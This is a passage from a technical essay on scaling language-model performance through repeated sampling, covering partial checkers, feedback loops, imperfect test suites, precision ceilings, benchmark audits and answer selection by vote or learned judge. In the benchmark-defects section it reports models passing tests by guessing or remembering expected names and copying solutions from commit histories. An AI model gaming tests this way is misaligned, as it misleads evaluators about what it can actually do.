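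Unlike most long tasks, the experiment also supplied a correct strategy in the prompt, so the model only had to carry out the steps.

### Checking unfinished work

The saving from 21 million steps to 40 depends on a check that can judge unfinished work. Botta and colleagues define such a check as one that accepts the beginning of an answer exactly when some continuation makes it correct. This is a much stronger requirement than checking finished answers. A full Sudoku grid is easy to check, but a half-filled grid with no repeated digits may already be impossible to complete, and finding out can take as much work as solving the puzzle.

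Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) prove in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* that a problem can have a fast check for finished answers without having one for partial answers. Their example is the task of making a logical formula true by setting its variables to true or false, one at a time. Checking a finished set of values is easy because a computer only has to evaluate the formula.

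For any formula F, the formula "x or F" has a solution, because setting x to true satisfies it. But setting x to false is a good first step only if F has a solution. A fast check that always judged that step correctly would therefore decide whether any formula has a solution, which most computer scientists believe no fast method can do. Under a similar assumption, the proof also rules out even fast checks that never reject a good step and catch only a modest fraction of the bad ones.

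This is a worst case, but many tasks have partial checks. Lean checks a lemma as strictly as it checks a whole theorem. *LeanMarathon* (2026) used this to translate recent research on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős into Lean. Each part of the work contained between 44 and 147 lemmas and theorems. The proofs already existed on paper, so the steps were largely known.

Lean can confirm that a lemma is true, but when there is no known proof to follow, it can't confirm that the lemma helps to prove the theorem. Adamczewski describes how AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system, handles this when searching for proofs of open conjectures. It keeps a collection of unfinished proofs and has a second language model rank them by plausibility, clarity and novelty, because no objective score for a partial proof exists. The final check is close to perfect, but the search relies on a model's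 ranking of which unfinished proofs look promising.

### Learning from earlier attempts

Complete attempts can also guide the search. The simplest method is revision, in which the model sees its last answer, perhaps with the error messages from failed tests, and tries again. Tree search develops several partial answers, extending the promising ones and dropping the rest, so it needs a way to judge unfinished answers. Evolutionary search, which Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses, keeps a pool of scored answers and asks the model for variations on them.

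The factor-of-N limit does not apply to feedback methods as a whole, because each round changes the distribution that later attempts come from. Feedback could therefore do far better than independent sampling, but it can also make the model repeat its mistakes.

*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compared independent attempts with chains in which the model saw its earlier answers. The tests used 30 questions from the 2025 AIME and 167 programming problems, with models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini families. Independent attempts did better than the same number of chained ones. The gap remained, and sometimes grew, when a perfect verifier chose the best answer from each group.

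One experiment tested whether the longer prompts were to blame by putting up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code before the programming problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 62.2% with no added code and 63.2% with 32,000 tokens of it, so length made no real difference. The main cause seems to be that the models copied themselves. When they saw earlier answers, they reasoned for much less time and produced more similar solutions.

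On one question, Qwen3-14B had to count triples of numbers whose cubes sum to a multiple of 3^7. Its seventh and eighth answers used the same wrong shortcut in almost the same words, and both gave 147 instead of 735. Error messages did not always prevent such repetition. On a programming problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept failing the same test, and its fifth, seventh and eighth programs were identical.

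The chains did better with more complete feedback. Gu and colleagues gave the models the errors from every test used for grading, including those normally hidden, so the feedback always included a reason when a program was wrong. The chains then caught up with independent attempts for two of the three models tested, but not for the smallest. A user with weaker tests can't count on the same improvement. The chains also used less computation on reasoning per answer, which may explain some of the gap between them and independent attempts.

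How much a model gains from an error message also depends on its ability. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) compared up to five rounds of repair with five independent attempts on Chen and colleagues' 164 programming problems. Weaker models tended to do better with independent attempts and stronger ones with repair. The two methods also used different temperatures, so feedback may not explain the whole difference. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) cites an earlier experiment whose results are consistent with this. Models gained only modestly from repairing their own drafts because their feedback was poor, and the largest gains came when a stronger model repaired a weaker model's drafts.

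Feedback is most useful when the check gives a score that can improve gradually. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) had models speed up small routines for computer hardware, where each version has a measured running time. At equal budgets, revision consistently beat parallel sampling, probably in part because many small corrections work better than one large change. But feedback made the output erratic when the model was weak in the target programming language.

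In *ALE-Bench* (2025), a set of optimisation contests, four hours of revision with score feedback raised every model's average performance, by over 400 points across the models. That gain combines the effects of feedback and many more tries.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, separate the two. They compared three ways of searching for programs:

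- independent sampling, which keeps the best program;
- a simple sequential method, which shows the model a random selection of its earlier working programs;
- complex published systems, mainly the evolutionary system ShinkaEvolve.

On nine mathematical optimisation problems, with a budget of $20 per problem for each method, independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four and the sequential method did so on six. On ten ALE-Bench tasks, with 50 programs per task, each of these simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. ShinkaEvolve had only one run on each mathematical problem, so single results may be luck. One of its developers helped with the runs, which makes an unfair setup less likely.

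Feedback mattered more in ten machine learning competitions with a 24-hour limit each. Independent sampling matched or beat AIDE, a system built for such competitions, in only two of them, while the sequential method did so in six. So seeing earlier programs helped, even though the sequential method did not select the best ones.

How people set up the problem mattered more than the search method. On one problem, all the methods improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521 (lower is better). After Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so the search covered a larger class of functions, every method reached 0.3482 on the same $20 budget.

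The results on open conjectures also favour simple methods. With at most $50 per conjecture, a plain loop in which Claude Opus 4.8 wrote proofs and read Lean's feedback resolved 147 of the 492. AlphaProof Nexus, which used an elaborate evolutionary search, had resolved 44 at a similar cost per success. But its model was about three months older, so the difference can't all be due to the method. The plain loop also used feedback on every turn, so the comparison isn't evidence against feedback.

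### Near-copies and how to avoid them

Independent attempts can also be too similar. They come from the same model and prompt, so randomness often changes the wording but not the approach. If the model's usual approach to a problem is wrong, most of its attempts fail for the same reason.

Sunkaraneni and colleagues measured the effect on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, solved 67.0% with one attempt, and covered 79.0% with eight and 79.2% with sixteen. The first eight attempts left about 105 issues unsolved, and the next eight solved just one of them. If the model had even a 10% chance per attempt on each of those issues, it would have solved more than half of them in the next eight attempts. Some of them may be blind spots, where p is exactly zero.

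Near-copies among the attempts may also explain why coverage fell during reinforcement learning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). While the single-attempt success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, coverage at 256 attempts steadily fell.

A different prompt can change p. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve on the problem of packing 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. It reached its developers' best reported result in all three runs with a prompt full of expert hints, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. Three runs per prompt is a small sample, but a hint that raised p from 0.001 to 0.05 would help about as much as making fifty times as many attempts. *TIPCODER* (2026) automates the writing of hints by training a second model to write short tips for each programming problem, so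 that the search varies the instructions as well as the solutions.

Using several models protects against relying on one that can't solve the problem. Suppose a user has five models and doesn't know that only one can solve the problem, with probability 0.1 per attempt. Fifty attempts from that model would succeed 99.5% of the time, while fifty from any other would never succeed. Ten attempts from each of the five succeed 65% of the time. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove more generally that splitting attempts evenly among k models requires at most about k times as many attempts as knowing the right model in advance.

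Variety does not remove every failure, since even the 175 systems in Iyengar's pool left some of the same 500 issues unsolved.

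## Checks that sometimes accept wrong answers

Most real checks are imperfect. A test suite runs a program on a limited set of inputs, so a program can pass and still be wrong on others. The user then hands in a wrong answer without knowing it. Extra attempts make the user more likely to find an answer that passes, but also more likely to accept a wrong one.

### The formula for verified success

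Iyengar proves an exact formula for a verifier that accepts or rejects each attempt, when the user submits a randomly chosen accepted answer. Iyengar assumes that attempts at a given problem are independent.

1. The model produces a correct answer and the verifier accepts it with probability a = τp.
2. The model produces a wrong answer and the verifier accepts it with probability f(1 − p). An attempt therefore passes, rightly or wrongly, with probability s = a + f(1 − p).
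3. At least one of N attempts passes with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N.
4. Choosing at random among the answers that passed gives the same result as shuffling all N attempts and taking the first one that passed. That answer is correct with probability a/s, however many attempts failed before it.

Multiplying the results of the last two steps gives

verified success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

More attempts push the second factor towards 1 but leave the first unchanged, so verified success stops at a/s, the precision ceiling.

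Suppose that p = 0.01 and that the verifier accepts every correct answer:

| Attempts | Coverage | Verified success if f = 0.01 | Verified success if f = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.2% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 44% | 61% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 50% | 91% |

If each attempt is correct with probability p = 0.01, the model writes on average 99 wrong answers for every right one. Even with a false positive rate of 1%, the verifier accepts about one of those 99, so about half of the accepted answers are wrong.

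The ceiling on accuracy is easier to work out with odds. If each attempt is correct with probability p, the odds of a correct answer are p to 1 − p. A verifier that accepts correct answers at rate τ and wrong ones at rate f multiplies those odds by τ/f among the attempts it accepts. With τ = 1 and f = 0.01, the odds improve a hundredfold. For a problem with p = 0.3, about 98% of accepted answers are then correct, but for one with p = 0.0001, only about 1% are. To be 90% sure of an accepted answer on the second problem, the user needs a verifier that accepts no more than about one in 90,000 wrong answers, even if it accepts every correct one.

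The problems that need the most attempts therefore also need the most reliable check. In the earlier set, half of the problems have p = 0.3, 30% have p = 0.01 and 20% have p = 0.0001. With τ = 1 and f = 0.01, these groups have ceilings of 98%, 50% and 1%.

| Attempts | Coverage | Correct answer handed in | Wrong answer handed in | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% | 1% | 84% |
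| 10 | 51% | 50% | 6% | 44% |
| 100 | 69% | 62% | 27% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 0% |

Verified success levels off at 64%, while coverage keeps rising towards 100%. Between 10 and 1,000 attempts, the share of correct answers rises by 14 points and the share of wrong ones by 30. With a false positive rate of f = 0.001, the ceiling for the whole set would be 79%, and with f = 0.0001 it would be 90%. To get the benefit of ten times as many attempts on hard problems, a user needs a false positive rate about ten times lower.

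An average false positive rate can make the ceiling seem lower than it is when the false positives are concentrated on a few problems. Suppose that p = 0.01 on every problem, and that the tests accept no wrong programs on 90% of the problems but accept one in ten wrong programs on the rest. The average f is 1%, but the ceiling over the whole set is 91%, compared with 50% if f were 1% on every problem. Real tests can show this pattern. Iyengar ran 80,403 of the contest programs that Brown and colleagues had released, using the public tests as the verifier and the full set of tests as the ground truth. The public tests accepted no wrong program on most problems but accepted many on a few.

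Iyengar proves that false acceptances can lower verified success by at most N times the average f, compared with a verifier that accepts the same correct answers and no wrong ones. With f = 0.01, the loss at ten attempts is at most ten points, and in the example above it is about one. A check can therefore look almost perfect in an experiment with ten attempts per problem, even though it would cap success well short of coverage at a thousand attempts.

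Forecasts that ignore the ceiling go wrong for the same reason. Iyengar fitted a power law to verified success from 32 attempts per problem on MATH and CodeContests, with a simulated verifier that accepted about a tenth of wrong answers. The power law's predictions for up to 8,192 attempts were off by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.9 for the formula's predictions. With the real contest tests, which rarely accept a wrong program, the errors were 2.8 and 2.1 points.

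Under the formula, the first accepted answer is as likely to be correct as any later one, so a user who picks at random among accepted answers gains nothing from further attempts at that problem. In simulations based on the contest data, stopping at the first acceptance saved 5% to 25% of the budget without lowering success. Using the saved budget on problems that had no accepted answer yet raised success by about half a point.

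### Weak models and weak tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, asked whether a weak model with unlimited attempts can match one attempt by a strong model when the tests are imperfect. They used HumanEval, the 164 problems that Chen and colleagues wrote for Codex, and MBPP, a set of simple programming tasks. The original tests served as the verifier, but they treated a program as correct only if it also passed HumanEval+ or MBPP+, versions to which other researchers had added many more tests.

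Each model made at least 200 attempts per problem on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o. Problems with inconsistent tests were removed, including 28 from MBPP on which every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, whichever model wrote it. That left 150 problems in HumanEval and 321 in MBPP.

One HumanEval problem is to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen-6B, an older open programming model, wrote a function that picks out the positive numbers but also converts them to whole numbers. It passes the original tests, which contain only whole numbers, but fails the extended tests, which include fractions. Another model, asked to sort a list of number words, wrote a program that drops repeated words, and it also passed the original tests.

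The lower a model's single-attempt accuracy, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. This held across several model families on both HumanEval and MBPP. The relationship was stronger on tasks where fewer than 90% of accepted programs were right, and these tasks account for most of the effect. They made up 70 of the 150 HumanEval problems and 128 of the 321 MBPP problems.

If a strong model's single-attempt accuracy (its average p) is higher than the weak model's accuracy among accepted answers (its precision ceiling), the weak model cannot catch up by resampling, no matter how many attempts it gets.

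In Stroebl and colleagues' simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, 58% of the problems are easy and 42% are hard. One attempt has a 0.87 chance of being correct on an easy problem and a 0.13 chance on a hard one. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. One attempt solves 56% of the problems, and repeated attempts can raise that to at most 72% (96% of the easy problems and 37% of the hard ones). A language model that solves more than 72% in one attempt therefore stays ahead of Llama 3.1 8B even if Llama makes a million attempts per problem.

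The result depends on what the tests miss, and these tests are old and short. It is also incomplete, because a model's accuracy among accepted answers is unknown for any problem where it never produced a passing program. Command Light, a small model from Cohere, produced no passing program for a substantial fraction of HumanEval problems after 1,000 attempts each. Stroebl and colleagues also assume that the extended tests catch every error. If they don't, the real ceilings are lower still.

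The study bears directly on Brown and colleagues' results for programs, in which three weaker models exceeded GPT-4o's single-attempt score. Brown and colleagues used the same tests to select programs and to grade them, so a wrong program that passed counted as a success, and the experiment could not show a precision ceiling. If Stroebl and colleagues had graded with the original HumanEval tests, their data would not have shown the gap between weak and strong models, for the same reason. The 56% on SWE-bench Lite is the share of issues for which some attempt passed the project's tests, and the share the model actually repaired may be lower.

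### When a wrong answer does harm

So far a wrong answer has counted the same as no answer. In practice it is often worse, since a program with a hidden bug may go into use. Stroebl and colleagues scored a correct program as 1, a problem with no passing program as 0, and a wrong program that passed as a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. They took attempts in random order until one passed and averaged the score over 1,000 reorderings of the 200 attempts at each problem. With a penalty of 4, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they examined, even though the score did not count the computation used.

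Later attempts are worse than earlier ones, even though each attempt is independent of the last, because a rejection makes it more likely that the problem is hard. In the simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of all problems are easy. That share falls to 17% among problems where the first attempt failed the tests, and to 3% after two failures. A program that passes on the third attempt is therefore almost always an answer to a hard problem, and only 37% of accepted programs for hard problems are correct.

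With these figures, the best limit is two attempts if a wrong program loses the user as much as a right one gains. If it loses twice as much, the best limit is one attempt. If it loses more than about five times as much, the user is better off not using the model.

For the Code Llama and Command families, the share of wrong programs among accepted ones rose much more slowly with the number of attempts, and the best number of attempts was much higher when the penalty for accepting a wrong program was low. Stroebl and colleagues couldn't find a reason for the difference. They also had no data on how much harm a wrong program does in real applications, so the five-attempt figure is only as reliable as the assumed penalty of 4. A hobbyist who tries a script on a copy of some files may reasonably allow hundreds of attempts.

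### Why strong models' errors are harder to catch

In 2026, Iyengar found that f rises with a model's ability. On HumanEval, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the rankings by f and by single-attempt accuracy were almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.97 (1 is a perfect match). The correlation was 0.95 across ten models on MBPP, and the three models he tested on CodeContests also had the same order on both measures.

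This is consistent with the finding that weak models produce more false passes, because the two groups measure different things. Stroebl and colleagues report the share of accepted programs that are wrong, while Iyengar reports the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. A weak model's wrong programs are mostly broken in obvious ways, so almost any test catches them. A strong model's wrong programs tend to be nearly right, so a larger share of them pass, but there are far fewer of them.

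Suppose that, on one problem, a weak model has p = 0.1 and f = 0.015, and a strong model has p = 0.85 and f = 0.31. The weak model's ceiling is 88% and the strong model's is 95%. The strong model has the higher ceiling even though the tests are about twenty times more likely to accept a wrong answer from it.

For HumanEval and MBPP, Iyengar reanalyzed attempts that Stroebl and colleagues had released and did not repeat the experiment. The CodeContests result is new because he ran those programs himself.

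He adds a refinement for verifiers that give a score. On 500 MATH problems, 16 of 19 reward models passed wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model more often than those from an 8-billion-parameter one when the same passing score applied to both. After he reset the passing score for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did so, which is what chance would produce. The stronger model's answers had scored higher whether right or wrong. A user can correct for this by changing a scored verifier's passing score, but can't do the same with a fixed test suite.

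For anyone who estimates f on one model and then switches to a better one, the old estimate will probably be too low.

### What false rejections cost

A verifier can also reject correct answers. If it never accepts wrong ones, this only makes the search longer. The chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted falls from p to τp, where τ is the fraction of correct answers the verifier accepts, so the average number of attempts rises from 1/p to 1/(τp). A verifier that rejects half of all correct answers doubles the average number of attempts, but verified success still approaches 100% as attempts increase.

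False acceptances do far more damage than false rejections. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of being correct. If the verifier rejects 10% of correct answers but never accepts a wrong one, getting a correct answer accepted takes 111 attempts on average instead of 100. If it accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones, the success rate can't exceed about 9%, however many attempts are made.

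False acceptances and false rejections interact because the ceiling depends on the ratio f/τ. Halving τ lowers the ceiling as much as doubling f. With p = 0.01 and f = 0.01, reducing τ from 1 to 0.5 lowers the ceiling from 50% to 34%. False rejections do little harm only if f is close to zero.

False rejections also reduce the number of problems solved when the user can make only one attempt. Iyengar analyzed public runs of a 32-billion-parameter software agent on SWE-bench Verified, using another model's estimates of the probability that each repair was correct. With one attempt per issue, submitting every repair solved 32.5% of the issues. Submitting only repairs with an estimate above 0.5 solved 25.1%, so the filter discarded about 23% of the correct repairs, with no second attempt to replace them. His method for choosing the threshold used no filter for one attempt, a lenient one for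 two, and a stricter one for four or more.

The argument that false rejections only increase the number of attempts needed assumes that some correct answers pass. If the tests reject every correct answer the model can write, then τ = 0 for that problem, and more attempts don't help. In 2024, Stroebl and colleagues thought it unclear whether this happens in practice. Audits of widely used test suites have since found many problems whose tests come close to rejecting every correct answer.

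### Defects in real test suites

Some tests pass a program on one run and fail the same program on another. Brown and colleagues found such flaky tests in 34 of the 300 SWE-bench Lite problems (11.3%). For 30 of these, even the reference repair sometimes failed. Two cases involved Python sets, which have no fixed order. The reference repair sorted the items, but some of the model's repairs did not, and these passed only when the items happened to come out in the expected order.

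Flaky tests can reject correct answers as well as accept wrong ones, and repeated sampling makes the false acceptances worse because each new attempt is another chance for a wrong answer to pass by luck. Brown and colleagues ran flaky suites 11 times for each attempt and took the majority verdict. If a faulty repair passes one run in five, majority voting cuts its chance of acceptance from 20% to about 1%. But if 250 attempts all had such a fault, there would still be about a 95% chance that at least one was accepted. When Brown and colleagues removed the 34 problems with flaky tests, the coverage curve looked much the same, so flaky tests do not explain their main result.

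Contest tests more often err by rejecting correct programs. Of the 140 CodeContests problems that Brown and colleagues used, 122 came with known correct solutions in Python 3. On 35 of those 122, some of these solutions failed the tests. One cause is that a problem may allow several correct outputs while the test accepts only one. Another is that a program generated many of the tests by altering existing inputs, and some altered inputs break the problem's rules, such as a zero where the problem statement specifies a positive number. Correct programs can do anything with such an input. The generated tests were added to catch wrong programs that earlier collections had accepted, so the attempt to lower f also lowered τ.

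OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found material faults in the tests or the problem description of 59.4%, or 82 problems:

- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests demanded details of implementation that the description didn't mention. One asks for a diagram tool to read Python's type annotations. Its tests import a function called get_annotation, so a repair that works perfectly but gives the function another name fails.
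- In 18.8%, the tests covered extra behaviour. The description of one problem came from a single bug report, but the programmers' original change had fixed three bugs, and the tests check all three.
- Another 5.1% had other faults.

These 82 problems are at least 16% of the whole set. The tests may therefore partly explain why Iyengar counted 26 issues that none of 175 systems had solved. A model can pass such tests by guessing or remembering the expected name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it mentioned that a later version of the software had introduced a parameter that the problem description did not explicitly require.

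The audit is biased toward finding false rejections because OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, where these are concentrated. It provides little evidence of how often the tests accept wrong repairs on the other 362 problems.

OpenAI then recommended another set, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Software agents reviewed the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final judgment, and confirmed 200. Five engineers per task, working separately, confirmed 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

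This audit looked for false acceptances. The engineers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks was that the tests accepted incomplete repairs, compared with 4.1% in the agent review.

The pass rate of leading models on these 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were broken, at least ten of those 80 percentage points came from broken tasks, which models passed through lax tests, lucky guesses or memory. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the set because some models copied the solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes. The copied code may well work, but copying it doesn't show that the model could repair a new bug.

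### Better tests raise the ceiling

The ceiling that Stroebl and colleagues describe can be attributed to the tests rather than the weak model. With p = 0.01, cutting f from 1% to 0.1% raises the ceiling from 50% to 91% with the same model. In their data, most of the effect came from the problems with poor tests, so repairing those test suites would remove most of the ceiling.

Adding more tests doesn't always lower f. The function that turned fractions into whole numbers would pass any number of further tests on whole numbers, but one test with a fraction would catch it. The tests need to vary in ways that expose a model's mistakes, so whoever writes them needs some idea of what those mistakes will be. The tests must also accept correct programs. A change to a verifier raises the ceiling only if it lowers f by a larger factor than it lowers τ.

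Recent evidence on whether stricter checking helps is mixed. In Iyengar's software-repair data, a stricter threshold worked better once there were four or more attempts. For model-based judges, he found that using the majority of nine verdicts raised the average ceiling on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 57% to 64%, but left it at 72% on the 500 MATH problems.

Good tests for real software have been hard to get, even with money and expert labour. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems, with three engineers per problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The faults in the 82 problems remained after that review. Neither audit sampled new attempts and checked them with repaired tests, so the audits don't show how much verified success would change.

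OpenAI reports that flaws in tests have recently become easier to find, because agents can read the code, run the tests and look through failed attempts. But its agents flagged fewer than half as many tasks as the engineers did for having tests that let incomplete repairs pass, which is the flaw that limits verified success. A user with a new bug also usually has no tests written for it, so software, often a language model, would have to generate them. Stroebl and colleagues used only tests written by people. They left open how model-written tests would change their results, but noted that such tests might reject some correct programs.

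## Choosing an answer by vote or by a learned judge

Many questions have no tests at all, good or bad. A user with a thousand answers to such a question has to compare them with each other or ask another model to judge them. Brown and colleagues tried three ways of choosing on their mathematics problems and used the answer key only to grade the results:

- a majority vote, which submits the most common final answer;
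- best-of-N, with scores from a reward model called ArmoRM;
- a weighted vote, in which each attempt counts according to its ArmoRM score.

On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.44% at 10,000, but the accuracy of the selection method that improved most rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. The extra attempts produced a first correct answer to about 20 more of the 128 problems, but the selection method chose correctly on only about one more. All three methods levelled off at around 100 attempts. ArmoRM ranked high for reasoning on RewardBench, a leaderboard of reward models, so it was not an obviously poor choice of judge.

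### Why a vote misses rare answers

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem in 1% of its attempts and one particular wrong answer in 5%. Ten thousand attempts contain about 100 right answers and 500 copies of the wrong one. The right answer is almost certainly among them, but a vote picks the wrong one, and does so more reliably as the sample grows.

*When More Sampling Hurts* describes a limit on voting. As the number of attempts grows, the most common answer converges to the mode, the answer the model is most likely to give. The vote's chance of success on a problem therefore tends to 1 if the mode is correct and to 0 if it isn't. Over a set of problems, the vote's accuracy levels off at the share whose mode is correct, which the paper calls the modal ceiling. The limit for coverage is the share of problems with p above zero, which is usually much higher. The difference between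 the two limits is the share of problems that the model can solve but a vote can't.

A correct answer can win with less than half of the votes. If the model is right in 20% of its attempts and its errors are scattered over many different answers, the right answer still wins. The paper measured this effect with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small Meta model that made 256 attempts at each of 500 MATH problems. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, but its most common answer was right on 45%. So more than half of the vote's successes came from problems on which the model was usually wrong.

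In the same experiment, the vote had settled at its 45% level by about 64 attempts. The median "effective number" of competing answers was about 13. This number is the reciprocal of the sum of the squared probabilities of all the answers to a problem, so it is ten if ten answers are equally likely.

Extra attempts can also make a vote less accurate. Suppose each attempt has a 30% chance of giving the right answer and a 40% chance of giving one particular wrong answer, and the remaining answers are all different. A vote over 100 attempts is right about 11% of the time, and a vote over 1,000 is almost never right, while coverage approaches 100%. The paper's title is based on cases like this one, but on the 500 problems as a whole, the vote's accuracy stayed close to 45% after 64 attempts and didn't fall noticeably. The main drawback of drawing too many attempts for a vote was therefore wasted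 computation.

The paper also describes a "correlation ceiling", which limits how precisely repeated attempts can measure a benchmark score and is unrelated to choosing an answer. All attempts at one problem share its difficulty, so they provide less information about a model's average success rate than attempts at different problems would. In Brown and colleagues' mathematics data, 10,000 attempts at one problem provide only about as much of this information as two independent attempts. Adding problems therefore improves the score's precision more than adding attempts does.

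### What learned judges add

A learned judge takes a problem and one attempt at it and outputs a score or a verdict. In principle it can pick an answer that appears only once, because it judges each attempt separately instead of counting matching answers.

Developers can train a reward model on any outcome they can label, from whether a solution is correct to how far a message shifts a reader's opinion. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* trained one on 31,701 geometry solutions, each labelled by whether its final number was right. The vote weights each attempt by its estimated probability of being correct. On 441 hard problems with 16 attempts each, this method reached 38.0% accuracy, compared with 24.2% for a single attempt. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, was 68.9%.

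The results were especially poor when the right answer appeared only once or twice among the 16 attempts, which is when a plain vote is weakest and a judge would be most useful. As with Brown and colleagues' methods, accuracy had nearly levelled off while coverage was still rising.

The table compares the weighted geometry vote and three plain votes by how much of the gap between a single attempt and full coverage each one closes. The GSM8K and 500-problem figures come from *When More Sampling Hurts*, and the figure for the vote on 128 MATH problems comes from Iyengar.

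| Problems | Model | Attempts | One attempt | Vote | Coverage | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 10,000 | 77% | 87% | 100% | 43% |
| MATH, 128 problems | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 10,000 | 27% | 43% | 98% | 22% |
| MATH, 500 problems | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 256 | 27% | 45% | 88% | 30% |
| Hard geometry (weighted vote) | Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 24% | 38% | 69% | 31% |

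Even without a reliable check, the votes beat a single attempt by 10 to 18 points. But on the three harder sets, they achieve less than a third of the possible gain.

The user can also ask a general language model, with no special training as a judge, whether an answer is correct. Iyengar analyzed the verdicts of eight such judges on answers that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had given to the 500 MATH problems. On average, the judges accepted 93.1% of the correct answers but also 50.7% of the wrong ones, so an acceptance multiplied the odds that an answer was correct by only about 1.8. Checking the cubic equation by substitution, even with careless arithmetic, multiplied the odds by ten.

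Combining many weak judges can improve the choice of answer, though the gain may not carry over from mathematics to other subjects. Weaver (Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2025) merges the outputs of weak verifiers into one score. In Iyengar's analysis, submitting the answer with the highest Weaver score solved 86% to 93% of the 500 MATH problems with 4 to 64 attempts each, compared with about 81% when using the judges' verdicts. Since coverage can't exceed 100%, Weaver left a gap of at most 14 points. On GPQA, which tests graduate-level science, Weaver reached only about 43%, below the 46% to 49% achieved using the verdict of just one of its judges.

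Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, trained a second model to reconstruct the reasoning from the problem and the final answer, and used it as a judge. It scores each attempt by how likely the attempt's reasoning is, given the answer it reached. The idea is that reasoning should be more likely in hindsight when the answer is correct. With this training alone, the second model tended to ignore the answer, so Korman also trained it to assign higher probability to the reasoning in correct attempts than in wrong ones.

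He tested the judge on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Selection accuracy rose from 75.3% with a majority vote to 96.9% with the judge. The 96.9% presumably counts only puzzles with at least one correct attempt, since 32 attempts covered 91% of the puzzles. The test used a single model with 0.6 billion parameters, and the task doesn't need a learned judge because a calculator can check any answer. The result shows that a trained judge can close most of the gap between majority voting and perfect selection, but not that it would do so where no other check exists.

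All of these judges predict whether the final answer is right. Graders trained on proofs, such as the one behind DeepSeek's proof-writing model DeepSeekMath-V2, check the steps of an argument instead. The two methods can give very different verdicts. In the geometry study, GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, checked the reasoning in one solution to each of 195 problems. All the solutions had the right final number, but the model wasn't told this. It judged the reasoning supported in 12 cases, refuted in 181 and uncertain in two. Human reviewers agreed with all 20 of the verdicts they checked, and a second model agreed with 33 of 34.

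A grader this strict would suit a user who needs a proof, but for a user who needs only the final number, it would reject nearly all the correct answers. The audit also suggests why selection is so hard on these problems. If the reasoning behind right answers is as bad as the reasoning behind wrong ones, a judge can't easily tell them apart by reading it. Brown and colleagues found mostly sound reasoning behind correct answers to school word problems, so reading the reasoning should help a judge more there.

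### When the highest score misleads

Best-of-N is especially sensitive to a judge's errors because it always submits the attempt with the highest score. More attempts can therefore lower verified success, which can't happen in the accept-or-reject case. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy on word problems began to fall after about 400 solutions per problem.

Iyengar gives an exact formula. Let H(y) be the probability that an attempt scores y or less, and let Y be the score of a random correct attempt. If no two attempts have the same score, then

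success = N·p·E[H(Y)^(N−1)]

Any of the N attempts could be submitted. A given attempt succeeds if it is correct, which has probability p, and the other N − 1 attempts all score lower. As N grows, the winning score moves towards the top of the scale. The success rate therefore tends to the share of correct answers among the attempts with the very highest scores, and the judge's performance on ordinary attempts stops mattering.

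Suppose that on one problem a judge gives these scores:

| Score | Share of attempts | Correct among them |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 69% | 8% |
| High | 30% | 80% |
| Perfect | 1% | 40% |

One attempt is correct about 30% of the time. Best-of-N with ten attempts succeeds 74% of the time, because usually at least one attempt gets a high score and none gets a perfect score. With 100 attempts, a perfect score appears 63% of the time, and the success rate drops to 55%. With 1,000 attempts, the success rate is 40%. The judge is quite good overall, and its only fault is that it gives a perfect score to a rare kind of wrong answer.

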